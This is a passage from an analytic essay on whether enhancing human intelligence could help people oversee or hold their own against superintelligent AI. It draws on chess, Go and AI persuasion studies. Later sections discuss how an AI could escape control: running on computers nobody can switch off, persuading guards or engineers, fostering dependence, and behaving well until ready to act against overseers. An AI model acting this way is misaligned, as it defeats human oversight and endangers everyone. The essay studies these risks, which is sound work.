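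### How wide the human range is

The argument is weakest where it infers a narrow range of ability from the similarity of human brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow car with a broken fuel tank is easy to speed up because it already contains almost all the design work for a fast car, whereas someone who has built a slow car from scratch still has most of that work to do.

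Much of the variation in human intelligence may likewise come from harmful mutations, which keep a shared brain design from working as well as it could. Evolution removes these mutations slowly while new ones keep appearing, so people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to design a better brain. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI developers can get from average human ability to genius.

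Direct comparisons also suggest that the range of human ability is wide. AI Impacts cites 1957 research in which the top scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that in many tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Some of these differences come from training, so they don't measure intelligence alone.

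A wide human range weakens the drawing more than the conclusion, because even the most capable people could still be far behind a superintelligence.

### How long a gain would keep people ahead

If AI passes through the human range at a steady pace, a gain at the top of the range delays the moment when AI overtakes the best people:

delay = gain × time AI takes to cross the range ÷ width of the range in SDs

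The range from an average person to the best person alive is about 6 SD, so a gain of 2 SD adds a third to the time AI takes to cross that range. The next table applies this to fields where AI has already crossed it.

| Field | Time to cross | Delay from 1 SD | From 2 SD | From 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 years | 8 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| Draughts | 38 years | 6 years | 13 years | 19 years |
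| Go | 30 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| StarCraft | 20 years | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Recognising images | 3 years | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |

AI Impacts gives the times for chess and for StarCraft, a fast computer war game in which AI had reached a high professional level but had not passed the best players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* measures the draughts figure from a program shown on television in 1956 to the 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than anyone by 2017, so 30 years is a minimum.

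Some of these crossings cover much less than 6 SD. The three years for image recognition cover only the gap between an untrained person and a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). A Go beginner also differs from a champion mainly in practice, and could have any IQ. The table therefore shows how strongly the delay depends on the speed of progress, but it is not a forecast.

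FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems assembled by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in the original problems. Nobody has measured how an average person and the best mathematicians would score either, so the 14 months show only how long AI took to go from solving few of the problems to solving nearly all of them, not how long it took to go from average to top human ability.

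If general ability rose as fast as this score did, a gain of 2 SD would keep people ahead for about five extra months. At the pace of chess programs, it would keep them ahead for 17 extra years. The recent score is probably the better guide to today's AI, since the board-game programs were specialised and small teams improved them over decades. But a benchmark can rise faster than the abilities people care about.

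Either delay applies only if the enhanced people are already working when AI matches the most capable unenhanced humans. If AI reaches that level before the 2050s, it will probably be more capable than the enhanced people when they start their careers.

AI progress does not stop at the top of the human range. In October 2017, DeepMind announced a version of its Go program AlphaGo that had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat the world's top-ranked player in May. By the Elo formula, winning 89 per cent of games means a lead of about 360 points. The program had therefore improved more in about five months than an overseer would by gaining 2 SD, which the illustrative estimate put at between 63 and 318 points.

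### The best player and the best engine

Chess has the most precise measurements of a contest between people and superhuman programs. Magnus Carlsen, the only player above 2800, is rated 2804 on the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), a group that rates chess programs by playing them against each other, put Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games.

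The difference is 988 points. The two lists use different scales, because the programs on the CCRL lists play only other programs, but if the scales were the same, Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the newer Stockfish 18 ratings of 3829 and 4093 on two lists for games with rearranged starting positions. If the best engines were rated 3600, a lower estimate, Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games. On any of these figures, he would lose nearly every game.

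Chess therefore supports Grace's view that the range of human ability is wide, but it gives little reason to expect that humans could hold their own. A beginner is rated about 800, so the champion is 2,000 points above a beginner and only about 1,000 below the engine. Human ability covers two thirds of the distance from beginner to engine, but the champion still has almost no chance against the engine.

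If 6 SD of intelligence accounted for all 2,000 rating points between a beginner and Carlsen, which is a very generous assumption, a gain of 2 SD would be worth 667 points and raise his expected score against Stockfish to about 14 per cent. A gain of 3 SD would make him its equal. The assumption is generous because most of the difference between beginners and champions comes from practice and from talents specific to chess. If 2 SD were worth 63 to 318 points, his expected score would rise only to between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

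### How much a head start is worth

People can still beat superhuman chess programs if they start with enough extra material. Since 2024, strong players have tested this against Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Leela gives "odds" by starting without one or more of its pieces.

In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight slow games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a knight. Benjamin had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Benjamin, then 60 and rated 2473, won 4.5 to 3.5. He won the first two games by keeping the position closed, with symmetrical pawns, a structure that chess engines have long handled badly.

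Far stronger players lost when they had less time. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the highest-rated players in the world, played Leela with the same knight advantage, but with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He scored 2 points out of 16 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 such games. Nakamura later lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

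Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the matches, has estimated how strong a person must be to score half the points with each advantage. The slow-game figures below draw on Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the last figure comes from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| What Leela gives up | Time for the person | Rating needed to score half |
|---|---|---|
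| One knight | Slow | About 2600 |
| One rook | Slow | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Slow | About 1750 to 2000 |
| One rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | About 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | About 2580 |

If the best engines are rated 3600 or above, starting without a knight offsets a lead of roughly 1,000 rating points in slow chess. Starting without a rook instead lowers the rating a person needs by another 200 points. Kaufman values a rook at about one pawn more than a knight at the start of a game, so an enhancement that adds 200 rating points would help a player about as much as removing one more of Leela's pawns.

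Thinking time matters even more. Playing without a rook against top players, Leela performed at 2909 in fast games and at 2321 in the slow tournament in Jerusalem, although it moved at blitz speed in both. Extra thinking time therefore raised the human players' performance by almost 600 points, about twice the upper estimate for a gain of 2 SD. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* also reports that more time helps the weaker side much more than the side giving odds. An AI that thinks and acts much faster than people would deny them that extra time in every contest.

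A large advantage also leaves little room for error. In Jerusalem, people won only 5 of the 31 games they started a rook ahead, and Leela won 18. Nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost at 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made a serious mistake.

A head start is worth less when programmers prepare for it. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version of Leela by 7 to 3 with a knight advantage. After the developers trained Leela for games at odds, it beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang by 9.5 to 4.5. By March 2026, Leela could give up its queen for a knight in fast games and still beat most grandmasters. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

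### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Go gives more reason for hope, because people found a way to beat a superhuman program without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their best attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that even a moderately good human player would see.

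In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and a member of the research group, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attacking programs were otherwise poor at Go. No single ranking fits the results, since human amateurs could beat these programs, the programs beat KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the flaw in three ways. They trained KataGo on positions that contained the trap, ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a new program with a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each version. Many of these attackers used variations of the original ring.

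This is strong evidence that an AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an ordinary person can exploit. Pelrine did not need to be more intelligent than the professionals who lose to KataGo. If general AI systems have similar flaws, knowing about one could help more than any plausible gain in IQ.

But he had help that people might not have against a hostile AI. An attacking program with access to KataGo had already searched for the flaw over a huge number of games, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats during the match. A general AI might change its approach after one loss, prevent anyone from studying it, or search for flaws in people by the same method. If people could lose only once, they also couldn't practise against the real opponent. Enhanced researchers would be most useful for finding such weaknesses beforehand, in AI systems still under human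 control.

### Persuading people

An AI that cannot overpower people might persuade them to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether the most skilled human persuaders can compete with AI. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

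The 56 elite debaters included four world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had good reason to try hard, since they chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win £1,000. The next table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
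|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies reliably matched the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

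The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

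These results suggest that rules limiting the AI would help humans more than enhancement would. Within each group, people's persuasive effects had an SD of only about 0.7 points. If a 3 SD gain in intelligence also raised someone's persuasiveness by 3 SD, it would add 2.1 points, about half of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. That assumption is generous, since intelligence is only one part of being persuasive. A higher IQ also would not let anyone type 294 words in a second. Limiting the AI's message length and speed closed the whole gap.

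The AI also influenced what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human effect was no longer detectable. An AI would also have to reach its targets and hold their attention, which is harder outside a paid study. These limits would offer little protection if the AI needed to persuade a guard or an engineer to do one thing on one day.

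### Treating intelligence as a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against the common mistake of ranking people and AI on a single scale and assuming that the higher-ranked side must win. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others and, even within a single area, will make surprising errors that few people would. The KataGo ring exposed one such error. The odds games also show that a weaker player can win with a large enough advantage in material and time.

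Speed and numbers also matter, and some people make the opposite mistake of ignoring them by comparing one enhanced person with one AI. Even if people at +7 could solve any problem a certain AI could, they would lose a race to develop weapons or take control of computers if the AI worked a hundred times as fast. The persuasion study shows the effect of speed on a small scale, because the AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time available.

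It is a mistake to compare only levels of intelligence and leave out how long each side has, how many are working on each side, and what each side controls at the start. People may make this mistake whether they say that a person at +7 would be "an ant" to a superintelligence or that geniuses could outwit it.

### What people start with, and when they lose it

The strongest argument that people could hold their own is that they begin with nearly everything an AI would need. They own the data centres and power stations, make the chips, command the police and armies, and decide which systems an AI may use. They can also test an AI, limit it or shut it down before it has done anything.

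People also have some practice at controlling things more capable than themselves. AI Impacts points out that groups and institutions routinely outperform individuals, and that people have often tried to control them. Courts, auditors and elections restrain companies and governments that no single person could outthink. The comparison is limited because institutions consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave, and because a company cannot copy its whole staff overnight.

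A small gain could matter while these advantages last. A security team that was slightly more able might find a flaw before an AI used it, or notice signs of deception while shutting the system down was still easy. The gain could also help people keep their head start for longer. If the AI's lead grows at a steady rate, then:

time people can hold out = (head start + gain) ÷ yearly growth in the AI's lead

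For example, suppose the head start offsets 1,000 rating points, as a knight roughly does in slow chess, and the AI begins level with people in ability. If the AI's lead grows by 200 points a year, people can hold out for five years, and a 200-point gain in human ability adds a sixth year. If the lead grows by about 870 points a year, as fast as AlphaGo improved in 2017, people can hold out for about 14 months, and the same gain adds less than three months.

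People would lose most of their head start once an AI could run on computers that nobody could find or switch off, because they could no longer end the contest by cutting the power. They would lose more of it if robots could maintain the power stations and build new chips without human workers. A very persuasive AI might get around both limits earlier by recruiting people with access to what it needed.

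People could also give up their advantage by becoming dependent on an AI. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on it, shutting it down might do so much damage that no government would do it, even with good evidence of danger. The first move is the easiest part of the advantage to lose, because an AI that behaved well until it was ready to act would give people no obvious moment to move against it. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence while the system still seemed to be working.

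## Side effects: faster AI development, and whether enhanced people could be trusted

Most enhanced people would never work on alignment, and some would build AI instead, so an enhancement programme could hasten the disaster it was meant to prevent. It would also give influence to people whom others might struggle to supervise.

### Faster AI research and slower regulation

Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to succeed, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects every reason he can find to think it would make AI more dangerous. He doesn't believe all of them, though he says some give him "real pause".

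He sorts AI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research greatly scales up methods that already work, in big data centres and with a lot of money and publicity. Blue research looks for new ideas, and a few people with ordinary computers can do it. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer over the decades.

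Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research most, because it is short of good ideas, whereas a company planning a larger training run has to wait for chips and electricity however clever its engineers are. Blue research may also appeal to very able people, since it is technical and ambitious and they can do it alone, but Red research attracts them with money and status. Red research has grown quickly despite public warnings about AI, so enhanced children might well join it too when they grow up. Enhancement could speed up Red research even before those children started work, if a government saw a rival enhancing its population and rushed to build AGI first.

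Regulation would gain less from enhancement. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger to politicians, but doing so takes a lot of routine work. Politicians then need time to absorb the argument, negotiate with other countries and resist lobbyists. Most of them would also have been born too early to be enhanced themselves. Blue research is also harder to police, because inspectors can look for a data centre's chips, power supply and heat, but a new theory leaves no such traces.

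Benson-Tilsen warns that regulators might keep up with AI researchers for years and then abruptly lose control once the researchers became slightly too fast for them. He compares this to tax evasion and media piracy.

### Why a general speed-up changes the balance

Even if enhancement made all research faster, it could change the balance between safety and danger, because it speeds up only thinking. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, including elections, childhoods and the construction of power stations. Events would then happen in the same order, only sooner.

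To see what difference this makes, let *b* be the share of a task's time that depends on thinking, and *m* the number of times faster people think after a gain. Then:

time needed after the gain = time needed now × (1 − *b* + *b* ÷ *m*)

Suppose everyone working on each task gains 2 SD, which makes them think 2.25 times as fast (a factor of 1.5 per SD, the central guess for research output). The shares and present times in the next table are invented for illustration.

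| Task | Time that depends on thinking | Years needed now | Years needed after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI | 10% | 18 | 17.0 |
| Dangerous AI through larger training runs | 40% | 20 | 15.6 |
| Dangerous AI through new ideas | 80% | 30 | 16.7 |
| Alignment | 60% | 40 | 26.7 |

Every task finishes sooner, but regulation now comes after both kinds of dangerous AI instead of first. Alignment still comes last, but it trails the first dangerous AI by 11 years instead of 20. In this example, enhancement shortens the halt humanity needs but makes it harder to agree on one in time.

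The order depends on the numbers. If regulation took 12 years, for example, it would still come first after the gain. Asking which steps enhancement would leave as slow as before exposes the mistake. People who give a single rate of progress for "research" or "civilisation" probably haven't asked this question.

Even if enhanced people sped up alignment and AI capabilities research equally, alignment would not overtake capabilities. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and alignment is 40, doubling the speed of both brings them to 10 and 20, and the dangerous AI still arrives first. Benson-Tilsen adds that an aligned AI powerful enough to protect people would itself require advances in capabilities, so its builders would have to solve both problems while their rivals solved only capabilities.

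Enhanced people are unlikely to start work before the 2050s. If governments had already passed a law halting AI development and learned to enforce it by then, enhanced people could not help developers advance AI before the law took effect. This favours Yudkowsky and Soares's order, in which the halt comes before enhancement.

A halt would not remove the problem, because it mostly restrains Red research. Suppose that when a halt begins in 2028, dangerous AI needs 10,000 times as much computing power as anyone could hide from inspectors, and that new ideas halve this requirement every three years. A secret project could then build dangerous AI after about 40 years, in 2068. If everyone producing those ideas gained 2 SD in 2051 and then worked 1.8 times as fast, the project could succeed by 2060. Enhanced alignment researchers who also started in 2051 and needed ten years would finish in 2061,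 slightly too late.

This is close to a worst case, since only some of the people producing those ideas would be enhanced, and a strict halt might forbid some of their research. But the proposal depends on a halt lasting decades, and Blue research by enhanced people is one thing that could end the halt early.

### Whether alignment would gain as much as AI development

In the table above, alignment gains less from enhancement than Blue research does. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect this. People who build AI can see what current systems do badly, try many fixes and measure which ones work. A new training method can be combined with existing designs and data, so one idea quickly leads to others. But he thinks the most important alignment problems appear only in true AGI, which nobody can study yet.

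Alignment ideas also tend to rule out approaches. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science for which researchers have proved that whole families of plausible arguments cannot work. A newcomer who doesn't learn those results will probably waste time on a doomed approach. If alignment is similar, its researchers have to build on one another's work in sequence, so adding more researchers helps less.

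He may exaggerate the contrast. Anthropic's automated researchers made quick progress on alignment failures they could measure by trying many variations on known methods. His description fits the part of alignment that nobody can yet test, which is also the part Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to work on.

The size of the gain matters because, as Benson-Tilsen notes, AI development can use large numbers of fairly able people, while alignment may benefit mainly from a few extremely able ones. Raising the IQs of a random 1 per cent of the population by 2 SD would add about 1.8 million people with IQs of 160 or above, but only about 2,500 at 190 (+6 SD) or above. Suppose AI companies can use anyone at 160 or above and recruit one in 100 of them, while alignment needs people at 190 or above and attracts one in 1,000. The programme would then add about 18,000 AI developers and two or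 three useful alignment researchers.

The balance would be much better if 160 were enough for alignment, or if the gain went only to volunteers committed to working on it. A small gain for a large population looks worst, because it adds many capable engineers and almost nobody at +6.

### Reasons to expect a net benefit

Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to reduce the danger overall. He mainly argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Surgery takes more knowledge than cutting a patient open, for example, and running a reactor takes more than making nuclear material melt down. Someone who needs a safe AI may also get only one try, while someone who just wants a powerful one can learn from repeated failures, so more thinking should be more useful to the person who needs a safe one.

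The argument is strongest when people can already do the harmful thing. Extra ability would help surgeons a lot but would barely help people who want to stab someone. The argument is weaker for AI, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, safe or unsafe. If an unsafe one requires five more ideas and a safe one requires fifteen, coming up with ideas faster would produce the unsafe one first.

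Benson-Tilsen expects the abundance that enhanced scientists create to weaken the case for superhuman AI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and on schools for gifted children. He suspects that some clever children who are bullied or bored at school later turn to AI because it is an ambitious project they can pursue without anyone's permission. He calls this speculative and has no good estimate of how common it is. Abundance would do little to reduce the money and status that the first company to build AGI could expect.

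Able critics might have a more direct effect. An AI developer can currently tell himself that people who warn about AI don't understand the technology. That would be harder if thousands of people, all clearly more able and better informed than him, said that nobody should build it. But enhanced people would have to agree on that, and AI companies would hire some of them. Higher intelligence seems to do little to reduce people's bias towards their own views, so those employees might just defend their work more skilfully.

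He also thinks wide access to enhancement would help, because most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and enhancement would make them better at restraining the few who try. But ability matters less in regulation than in research, so enhancement might help the majority less than it helps the people they are trying to restrain.

Critics say that clever people tend to go into building AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that this is a serious fault in society, and that correcting it will probably take more intelligence. He may be right, but the correction would have to come before most of the enhanced people chose their careers.

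### The reversal test

People may object to enhancement simply because it is new. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a bias towards whatever already exists. In one of their examples, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. About 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent of each group chose the other group's service.

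Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who answers yes is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so they need to explain why the present level is best.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for reducing it, so raising intelligence would probably reduce it. He says this is not really a proof.

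The first line is open to dispute. Someone who thinks AI research is the main danger could say that less able researchers would build AI more slowly, which would make everyone safer. That person passes the test because they would prefer lower intelligence to the present level. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

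The present level of intelligence might also be better than either a higher or a lower one. Benson-Tilsen suggests that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord expect such transition problems to be temporary and the benefits of higher intelligence to be permanent. That is a good answer for tax codes and school curricula, which people can rewrite, but the harm would be permanent if the transition allowed someone to build a superintelligence that killed everyone.

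The test is also less informative about large changes. Bostrom and Ord point out in a note that a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Raising everyone's IQ by 3 points might make AI safer even if raising it by 45 made AI more dangerous. The test is therefore most convincing for gains too small to produce anyone who could solve alignment.

In their second version, the double reversal test, a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to make up the loss. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to keep poisoning the water to prevent this, so it is hard to see why giving people the therapy without the poison would be wrong.

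The thought experiment is persuasive about raising everyone's intelligence a little. It is less helpful when some people gain 2 or 3 SD and others gain nothing, because the danger depends on who gains and what work they do. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way to answer the test.

The reversal test can therefore show that an objection to enhancement needs a reason. Benson-Tilsen lists several such reasons, and the test cannot determine whether they outweigh the benefits.

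### Bostrom on enhancement and the control problem

Bostrom weighs those benefits against the risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He is interested in the control problem, which is how people could keep a superintelligence from acting against them. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, enhancement could bring the danger closer because it is itself a path to superintelligence, but it would also help people prepare, above all by making them better at solving the control problem.

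According to the outline, Bostrom doubts that people could contain a superintelligence, because it would probably see ways to influence the world that they had missed. Instead, they would have to design its values correctly. They would have to do this before they could learn from a failure, so he expects extra ability to be especially useful.

The chapter also recommends what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Enhancement could speed up both, so the principle does not settle whether to pursue it.

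His distinction between *state risks* and *step risks* is more useful here. A state risk grows with the time humanity spends in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared for it. Faster progress reduces a state risk if it ends the dangerous situation sooner, but it can increase a step risk if preparation falls behind.

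For example, a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of a fatal war adds up to 7.7 per cent over 40 years and 5.8 per cent over 30. Reaching a safe superintelligence ten years earlier would therefore avoid about 2 percentage points of risk. If hurrying raised the chance of a fatal mistake with the superintelligence by 5 points, waiting would have been better. By this reasoning, enhancement is worthwhile if it improves preparation more than it shortens the time available. Benson-Tilsen worries that Blue research might not do this.

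### Higher intelligence without more wisdom

A programme can raise only the traits it can measure, which in practice means IQ. Benson-Tilsen compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. If the comparison holds, more IQ could make poor judgement more destructive, a worry that goes further than the objection that most clever people show poor strategic judgement.

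The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a similar argument about technology in general in 2008. *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) summarises them as arguing that cognitive enhancement would accelerate science, and that a small, morally corrupt minority would use the results to do great harm. In the mid-twentieth century, only a few states could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu think millions of people may gain that power this century through biological weapons and other technologies. They therefore want to find ways to make people more moral first, and think there is a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement if this takes a long time.

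Their argument depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone needs an IQ of 160 to do it, and one person in ten million would want to. Among the roughly 253,000 people with such IQs today, the chance that at least one would want to is 2.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of the population gained 2 SD in IQ, that chance would be 19 per cent, and if they gained 3 SD, 73 per cent. These figures leave out the materials and equipment an attacker would need. They also leave out the many newly able people who would work on vaccines and other defences, though these defenders would have to succeed every time.

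The philosopher John Harris objects that Persson and Savulescu's proposal would delay research that saves lives. Fenton argues that it would also delay the moral enhancement they hope for, since making people more moral by biological means would still require major scientific advances. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise extend Harris's objection to the development of moral enhancement. This is a strong reply to anyone who would hold back all cognitive enhancement, but it does not show that the benefits would arrive before the weapons.

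*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* gives a different reply, that cognitive and moral enhancement are less separate than Persson and Savulescu assume. It argues that someone cannot flourish intellectually without certain moral qualities, so a programme that aims at intellectual flourishing must partly aim at those qualities too. That may be true of intellectual flourishing as philosophers understand it, but a clinic that chose embryos by a polygenic score for IQ would be aiming at something much narrower.

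Experiments give some reason to hope that intelligence and good behaviour go together. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test and had the members of each group play the prisoner's dilemma with one another repeatedly. In this game each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if both betray. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but the effect soon faded.

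The effect of intelligence was strongest where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger loss later. More intelligent players seem to have understood better that betraying others would mean losing their cooperation later. This matters for treaties and for research groups whose members deal with one another for years. The finding is less reassuring about a race to build superintelligence, because the winner might never face retaliation from the others. A far-sighted and selfish player could then have more reason to betray them.

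### People are harder to correct than AI

If enhancement works, enhanced people will gain influence even without seeking it. Suppose that for ten years, 1 per cent of the babies born worldwide gained 3 SD in IQ. These 13 million people would be a tiny minority of the population but almost nine in ten of those with an IQ of 160 or above. Any profession that recruited at that level would soon depend on them.

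Millidge thinks it is harder to make sure enhanced people can be trusted than to align AI. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, often without the AI being able to tell. They choose what it learns from, and they can pause it, copy it for experiments, change it directly or go back to an earlier version. Nobody can do any of this with a person. A child may also learn the opposite of what a teacher intended, and an experiment in raising trustworthy geniuses would take about twenty years.

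He also asks what anyone could do if the project failed. A company can retrain a dishonest AI, but if one in ten enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, society could hardly execute them or lock them all up for life. He sees no reason to assume that people start out trustworthy, since they want power, status and pleasure, and often behave worse when they get them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion on If Anyone Builds It. They argue that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives, which an AI may lack even if its developers trained it to sound human. They accept that enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but they think the risk is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

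Both sides could be right about the facts, because Millidge compares how much control people would have, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare the minds people would be trying to control. Restoring an earlier version of an AI helps only if developers notice a problem while they can still act, and a system that behaved well in every test would give them no reason to restore one. But ordinary human motives are only a limited comfort, because people with such motives have carried out coups and massacres.

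Millidge sees the differences between people as a disadvantage, since society would have to make every enhanced person trustworthy, whereas developers could align one AI and copy it. But these differences also let people check one another. Suppose each of 100 enhanced researchers has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to misuse a superintelligence. If any of them could switch one on alone, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that at least one person willing to misuse it could do so. If three researchers chosen at random had to agree, the chance that all three were willing to misuse it would be about one in 8,000. Requiring three copies to agree would not help with 100 copies of an AI that had a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, because they would all share the same flaw.

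A well-designed institution could provide this kind of protection, but only if the researchers' failings are largely independent. Benson-Tilsen warns that the first enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and criticise one another too little. Other people might also trust them too readily. Parents or governments that adopted enhancement early might be unusually reckless or hostile to rules, and could pass those attitudes on to the children. If the public persecuted enhanced people, some of them might stop caring what happened to everyone else.

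### How large a gain could be before the comparison with ordinary people fails

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on experience with existing people, so it is weaker at levels that few people have reached. Someone raised from +2 to +4 joins many others whose motives look like everyone else's, but hardly anyone is at +6 or above.

Enhanced people would also be harder to supervise. The next table shows how often an overseer at +4 SD would catch an enhanced person trying to deceive them. It uses the same illustrative figure as for AI oversight, with each SD multiplying a person's odds of winning a contest of deception by 1.5.

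| Level of the enhanced person | People alive at or above it | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 253,000 | 50% |
| +5 | 2,300 | 40% |
| +6 | 8 | 31% |
| +7 | 0 | 23% |
| +13 (an IQ of 295) | 0 | 2.5% |

Nothing changes suddenly at any level, and up to +7 several overseers working together, or other enhanced people, could still provide a useful check. The last row is close to Millidge's case, in which a mass programme could produce about ten million people a year with IQs that might reach 300 or more. His conclusion may be right for them, but it does not directly apply to a few hundred researchers at +6.

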